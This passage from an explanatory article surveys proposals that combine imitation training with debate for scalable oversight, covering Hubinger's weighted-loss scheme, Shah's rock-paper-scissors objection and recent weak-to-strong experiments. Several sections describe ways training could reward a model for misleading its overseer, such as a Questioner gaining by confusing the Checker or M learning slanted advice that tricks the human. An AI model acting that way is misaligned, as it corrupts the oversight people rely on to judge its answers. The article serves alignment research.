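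Without help, a model can split a problem very badly, which the averages don't show. In mathematics, recursion without hints lowered the score from 26.0% to 5.6%, while recursion with hints raised it to 32.0%. In computer science, the corresponding scores were 40.4%, 11.0% and 46.0%. If M had trained to copy the recursive answers produced without hints, it would have learned from answers much worse than its own. The problems in this test were built from connected parts, so a good way to split them existed. A person comparing two transit plans would have to find a good way to split the question, with no answer key to show whether she had done it badly.

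## Proposals that combine imitation and debate

Dividing a question badly into subquestions can lead to a wrong answer with no visible error, and imitative distillation gives nobody a reason to look for the mistake. Debate gives the critic a reason, but it rewards the critic for persuading the judge. Researchers have therefore proposed several ways to combine the two methods.

### A questioner that looks for errors

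Irving and colleagues divide amplification into three roles: an Answerer, a Questioner that chooses subquestions, and a Checker that combines the replies. In the 2018 experiments, a single human predictor acted as both Questioner and Checker, but their proposal separates the two roles so that each can learn differently. The Checker would still copy human decisions, while the Questioner would train as the Answerer's opponent and look for subquestions that help the Checker notice inconsistencies.

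The result is close to a debate, with the Answerer as proposer, the Questioner as critic and the Checker as judge. In the transfer-and-insolvency example, asking each volume about cancellation brings only truthful "no" replies. A Questioner rewarded for exposing errors might ask instead whether the buyer may transfer the contract and whether insolvency ends it, so the lawyer doesn't have to think of these questions herself. Two "yes" replies would contradict the Answerer's claim that there is no way out.

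Irving and colleagues don't specify the Questioner's reward, and a careless choice could make the Answerer less accurate. Suppose the Questioner earns a point whenever the Checker's answer differs from the Answerer's, and the Answerer then learns the Checker's answer. If the Answerer is right on 95 questions out of 100, a Questioner that exposes 80% of its errors earns 4 points. A Questioner that confuses the Checker on 10% of the correct answers earns 9.5 points, and the Answerer's accuracy falls to 85.5%. The incentive to mislead also grows as the Answerer improves, because fewer real errors remain to expose. This is a real risk, since the critic in the Qwen debate experiment learned to attack correct answers as well as wrong ones. A debate would at least reward the proposer for defending a correct answer, whereas an Answerer that only copies the Checker has no such incentive.

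Irving and colleagues also suggest adding imitation to debate by training the debaters partly on statements that people wrote. Arnesen and colleagues later did something similar by training their debaters to copy transcripts before training them on the judge's verdicts. But nobody in those transcripts was consulting the model being trained, so this wasn't imitative distillation.

### Choosing the better of two answers

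Christiano adds reinforcement learning to imitation by having the assisted human compare answers written by M. M writes two answers to a question, and she asks copies of M subquestions to help her pick the better one. Training then makes M more likely to write answers that she would pick. The copies' replies are evaluated in the same way, as if each subquestion were the main question. These comparisons can replace imitation or supplement it, with M also learning from answers she writes herself.

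The two answers compete, much as they would in a debate that ended after the opening statements. Christiano thinks the main difference from debate is that the copies that answer subquestions aren't defending either answer, as in ordinary amplification. They have less reason than a debater to slant their replies, but they also have no reason to point the lawyer to the transfer clause if she doesn't ask about it.

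Comparisons can teach M the truth even if the assisted human is only slightly better than chance. Say she picks the right answer with probability *q* when one answer is right and the other wrong, and picks at random when both are right or both are wrong. A right answer then wins more often than a wrong one by

*q* − ½

however often M is already right. If *q* is 0.6, the difference is ten percentage points in favour of the truth. But if some kind of wrong answer beats the truth 60% of the time, training favours that error by the same ten points.

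Another of Christiano's reasons for adding a reward was that imitating an answer can be harder than producing a good one. A language model writes its answer piece by piece, so to imitate well it must predict each piece from the ones before it. Suppose the human picks two large prime numbers, multiplies them, and writes down the product followed by the primes. This is easy for her because she chose the primes first. A model that predicts her text in order must factor the product, which may be practically impossible. With a reward for any correct answer of this form, M could learn to choose the primes before it starts writing.

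Christiano saw only one reason to avoid the reward, the difficulty of *informed oversight*, or judging a model's work well enough to reward it even though the model may know things the judge doesn't. He thought every approach would have to solve that problem anyway, so he saw no benefit in leaving out reinforcement learning. Hubinger was more sceptical and looked for a form of reinforcement learning that might ease some of his concerns.

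### A debate between assisted humans

Hubinger's suggestion in *Synthesizing amplification and debate* (2020) is to take the reward from a debate in which the debaters are assisted humans. One round of training goes as follows:

1. The training program draws a question.
2. An assisted human makes an argument, which includes the answer she thinks is right.
3. The program adds the argument to a shared record, with a trace of how she and the model produced it, so that the other side can inspect the model's workings.
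4. An assisted human decides whether this argument is a sufficient answer. If it isn't, the other side makes the next argument and the program repeats steps 3 and 4.
5. Once the debate stops, an assisted human decides whether the even-numbered or the odd-numbered arguments were more helpful. The opening argument is number 0, so it counts as even.
6. M trains on a reward from the verdict, on the difference between its own answers and the assisted human's, and on a penalty for catastrophic behaviour.

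The penalty comes from an assisted human who searches for situations in which M would do something catastrophic, and training lowers the probability she assigns to such behavior. The program can use M in place of the human whenever consulting her isn't worth her time.

Because the human writes the arguments, M earns its reward mostly by advising her. In his overview of safety proposals, Hubinger describes a general version of this scheme, in which M's actions are its answers to the human's questions and its reward depends on how well she performs a task using them. His example of such a task is debate.

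### Moving between imitation and debate

Hubinger lists several ways to combine these signals, and the simplest is a weighted sum. In simplified notation, M trains to lower

L(M) = α · D − (1 − α) · R + β · C

D is the average distance between M's answers and the assisted human's, R is the average debate reward, and C is the estimated probability of catastrophe. The weight α lies between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Apart from the penalty, M learns only by imitation when α is 1 and only from the debate reward when α is 0. Developers can change α during training, and Hubinger would usually end with α at 1, so that the final training target is HCH.

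The value of α determines whether M learns to give balanced or slanted advice. Suppose the lawyer is arguing that the buyer can't cancel, and she asks M about volume 7. A balanced reply is at a distance of 0.2 from what an assisted human would write, and she wins 70% of her debates with it. A slanted reply is at a distance of 1.0, and she wins 90%. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the average rewards are 0.4 and 0.8. The debate reward favors the slanted reply because it depends on whether the lawyer wins the main question, so the balanced reply has the lower loss only if α is above one third.

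Hubinger recognises this danger, writing that training M to change what a human does could encourage it to trick her. This training would also make it harder to check that M is myopic, because M would be learning to choose answers for their consequences. But M is rewarded only if the human can use its answers, which might lead it to explain itself more clearly and so make it easier to oversee.

The length of the debate also shifts the balance between imitation and debate. If the assisted human accepts the opening argument, there is no opponent, and M only learns to match an assisted human's answer. Longer debates bring the procedure closer to pure debate. Hubinger likes that this adjustment is automatic, since the debate stops at once if imitation is working well and otherwise continues.

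The adjustment works only if the assisted human can tell that an answer is inadequate. A lawyer with ten truthful "no" replies about cancellation would probably stop there, and nobody would mention the transfer clause. The rule would skip the debate in some of the cases where a critic is most useful. Developers could require a second argument on a random sample of questions, which would catch some of these mistakes.

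They could also maximize the debate reward while keeping the imitation loss below a fixed limit. Hubinger says the safety of this version depends on how they measure the distance from HCH, and on whether HCH still behaves well after small changes. In the contract archive, one changed reply out of 10,000 can reverse the final answer, so a small average distance would not be enough. The remaining option is to make the imitation loss part of the reward.

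Adding imitation to debate helps in practice because M gets feedback on every answer, not only after a verdict. The debate training, in turn, can help M learn long tasks where it's hard to tell which step mattered. But if α then rises to 1, M may lose what it learned from debate. Hubinger thinks the skills will last only if winning debates is closely related to giving HCH's answers, and he considers debate a good candidate for meeting this condition. He calls it "quite questionable" whether the procedure would be inner aligned, and expects this to depend on the tools available for inspecting the model.

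### Good advice for a biased player

Rohin Shah objected that the usual case for debate may not apply when humans write the arguments. That case is about the equilibrium between two players both trying to win, and the humans inside Hubinger's debaters don't behave as if they were in a zero-sum game. One could treat the human as a fixed rule that turns M's advice into an argument, but the best advice for M to give may then differ from the best argument to make.

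Shah's example is an adviser to someone playing rock-paper-scissors. The player dislikes paper, and when the adviser says "paper" she plays rock a third of the time. At equilibrium she should play each move a third of the time, so that no opponent can exploit her. If the adviser recommends rock, paper and scissors with probabilities *r*, *p* and *s*, she plays

- rock with probability *r* + *p*/3
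- paper with probability 2*p*/3
- scissors with probability *s*.

Setting each of these to ⅓ gives *p* = ½, *s* = ⅓ and *r* = ⅙. The adviser should recommend paper 50% of the time, scissors 33% and rock 17%.

A model that learns to copy her moves will instead recommend each move 33% of the time. She will then play too much rock, and if the model copies her again, its advice gets worse. The table shows how much worse it can get, with percentages in the order rock, paper, scissors.

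| | M's advice | Her moves | Opponent who always plays paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best advice | 17, 50, 33 | 33, 33, 33 | Wins 33%, loses 33% |
| M copies her once | 33, 33, 33 | 44, 22, 33 | Wins 44%, loses 33% |
| M copies her twice | 44, 22, 33 | 52, 15, 33 | Wins 52%, loses 33% |
| M copies her many times | 67, 0, 33 | 67, 0, 33 | Wins 67%, loses 33% |

In the last row, M matches the player exactly, so imitation training would not change M any further, even though the player loses to this opponent twice as often as she wins.

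Shah offered two possible defences of the procedure. The first is that anyone we trust enough to use in amplification or debate should do better with M's help than M does alone, so this kind of distortion may not arise. The second is that M might learn to give whatever advice leads the human to make true and useful arguments, though this could conflict with copying her, as it does in the game.

Hubinger replied that this was basically how he saw it. He mostly wants training to end in imitation, so he isn't very worried if the debate equilibrium changes a little. He also expects M to become nearly identical to Amp(M) in most cases, so developers could still recover the usual equilibrium by shifting the weight towards debate.

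That would work if M could eventually make the moves itself, because the player's bias would no longer distort them. But as long as she makes the moves, no adviser can satisfy both aims. Good play requires M to recommend paper half the time, while a model that matches her never recommends it. The conflict may be small in practice, since a careful human should improve M's advice far more often than she makes it worse. It is likely to be worst midway through training, when M and Amp(M) still differ and both signals influence M.

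### What odd and even turns are rewarded for

Another reader doubted that the reward would teach M to debate. If there is a correct answer that the judge might accept, M may learn to give it on both odd and even turns, since it earns the reward whenever that answer wins. The reader thought M would use the debate record as a kind of working memory, and would learn to end debates and to make the human's answers similar to its own.

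Hubinger had told Shah that the reward works as in ordinary self-play, which implies that the program credits each side separately. Separate credit matters because one model, M, advises both sides. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the two rewards always add up to zero, so M would learn nothing from their total.

Even with separate rewards, the two sides may agree. The 2018 rules also allow this, and it does no harm when the shared answer is right. When it's wrong, the second side has to find the error and convince the judge, and M may not have learned to do that if it has mostly practised repeating the answer the judge was likely to accept. M also helps the judge, so if M can't recognise an error, both sides and the judge could miss it.

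The reader also pointed out that a weak M might never help the human produce an argument that satisfies her, in which case the debate would never end. A limit on the number of arguments would prevent that, but some debates would then stop before anyone settled the question.

### Imitating a supervisor who has read a debate

More recent experiments have combined smaller parts of the two methods. In *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025) used debate to improve a weak supervisor and then trained a stronger model on the supervisor's answers. This resembles one round of imitative distillation, with a debate providing the assistance.

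The strong model was Qwen-14B and the weak one Qwen-7B. For each question, two copies of the strong model argued for three turns over whether a proposed answer was correct. The weak model trained on half the questions, using the debate transcripts and the true labels. It then labelled the other half, and a strong student learned from those labels. In the full method, four weak models each read a different debate about the same question, and the student learned from their average prediction.

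The table shows the percentage of test questions each model got right. The ceiling is a strong model trained on true labels.

| Task | Weak model alone | Student, no debate | Student, one debate reader | Student, four debate readers | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 90.0 | 91.5 | 91.7 | 92.6 | 93.4 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no reading questions) | 86.0 | 88.0 | 88.2 | 88.7 | 89.9 |
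| CosmosQA (everyday reasoning) | 87.5 | 88.2 | 88.4 | 88.8 | 89.8 |
| AnthropicHH (which reply people prefer) | 48.8 | 49.5 | 49.5 | 50.2 | 50.8 |

Lang and colleagues report the share of the possible improvement that each student achieved:

(student − weak model) / (ceiling − weak model)

With four debate readers, this share was between 57% and 77%, compared with 30% to 51% for a student trained without debate. These percentages correspond to small gains. The gaps were only two to four points wide, and the four readers added about one point at most. On AnthropicHH, even the ceiling is close to the 50% that guessing would score, so we can learn very little from that result.

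A single debate reader improved the student by no more than 0.2 points, so most of the gain came from combining four readers. Variety among the debates seems to have mattered, because four readers of the same debate did hardly better than one. Lang and colleagues don't report a comparison with four weak models that read no debate, which would show how much of the gain came from averaging. When they replaced debate with a single advocate for a randomly chosen side, the student did about as well as with no debate. They call this a weak comparison because the advocate defends the wrong answer half the time.

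Longer debates lowered accuracy, apparently because the strong model had trouble following long transcripts and its instructions. The debaters weren't trained to win, so the experiment can't show what happens when debaters learn to exploit the supervisor. The supervisor also learned from true labels, which a person facing questions beyond her ability wouldn't have. An earlier study, *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024), used a similar design on SciQ. There the weak model judged the debate by reading each side's final-round explanation, and labelled the questions for the student.

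### Training one model on a group's debates

In *DEBATE, TRAIN, EVOLVE*, Srivastava, Bi and colleagues (2025) trained a single model on the results of discussions among several models. In the main tests, three models answered a question and read each other's reasoning. If they disagreed, they revised their answers for up to five rounds, and a majority vote settled any remaining disagreement. One model then trained to reach the group's answer alone and replaced its earlier version in the group.

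In early trials, models often abandoned a correct answer to copy a confident wrong one. So the researchers told each model to say why its own answer might be wrong, name a flaw in two others' reasoning, and add a new step before changing its answer. On GSM-Plus, a set of hard arithmetic word problems, the rate at which models copied wrong answers without new reasoning fell from 28% to 13%.

Training used the reward

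*r* = 2 · [matches the group's answer] + 0.5 · [correct format] + 0.5 · e^(−length/120)

Each square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise, and length is in tokens. Agreement with the group therefore counts for most of the reward, and the formula doesn't depend on the true answer.

After one round, the six models tested gained an average of 8.9 points on GSM-Plus. They also beat the three-model debates by an average of 2.4 points, even though each model now answered alone. Results on other tests were less consistent. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, for example, lost 2.4 points on the easier GSM8K problems, and the researchers found that its training examples relied too much on shortcuts.

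For three of the models, Srivastava and colleagues compared this reward with two other ways to learn from the same debates: copying the debate answers by supervised learning, and learning to prefer the majority's answer over the alternatives.

| Qwen2.5 model | Before training | Copying | Preference | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 42.0 | 47.3 | 51.3 | 55.9 |
| 3 billion | 61.8 | 58.3 | 64.3 | 69.5 |
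| 7 billion | 68.6 | 67.9 | 69.9 | 74.7 |

Copying did worst for every model and made two less accurate than before. This fits the concern about imperfect imitation, since the reward let each model reach the group's answer in its own way. But this was one test on small models, and the reward also encouraged short answers in the right format, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of copying.

A second round raised scores by at most 0.8 points and made several models worse. The smallest model lost 2.8 points on GSM-Plus, though making its answers less random during training reduced this loss. Srivastava and colleagues warn that the method may do worse when the starting models are weak or their debates are poor. They also note that they tested it mainly on mathematics and common-sense questions.

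Despite its name, the method lacks the competition that defines debate as a training game. No judge picks a winner, and a model earns reward by agreeing with the others instead of exposing their mistakes. If the whole group settles on a wrong answer, training rewards that answer, as it does in majority voting.

### What nobody seems to have tested

There appears to be no published test of Hubinger's full procedure. The two recent experiments each include only a small part of it:

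| Part of Hubinger's procedure | Lang and colleagues | Srivastava and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Assisted humans write the arguments | No, untrained copies of the strong model do | No, the models do |
| Each side gains when the other loses | Opposing sides, but no reward for winning | No, the reward is for agreement |
| M learns to match the assisted answer | Yes, the student learns the supervisor's labels | Yes, mainly through a reward |
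| The improved M becomes the next assistant | No | Yes, for two rounds |
| A penalty targets catastrophic behaviour | No | No |

Neither experiment could show whether good advice and faithful copying conflict as they do in Shah's game. That conflict arises only when one model has to both copy a human and help her win. In Lang's experiment, the student copied labels but never advised anyone, and Srivastava's had no human whose arguments the model's advice could change.
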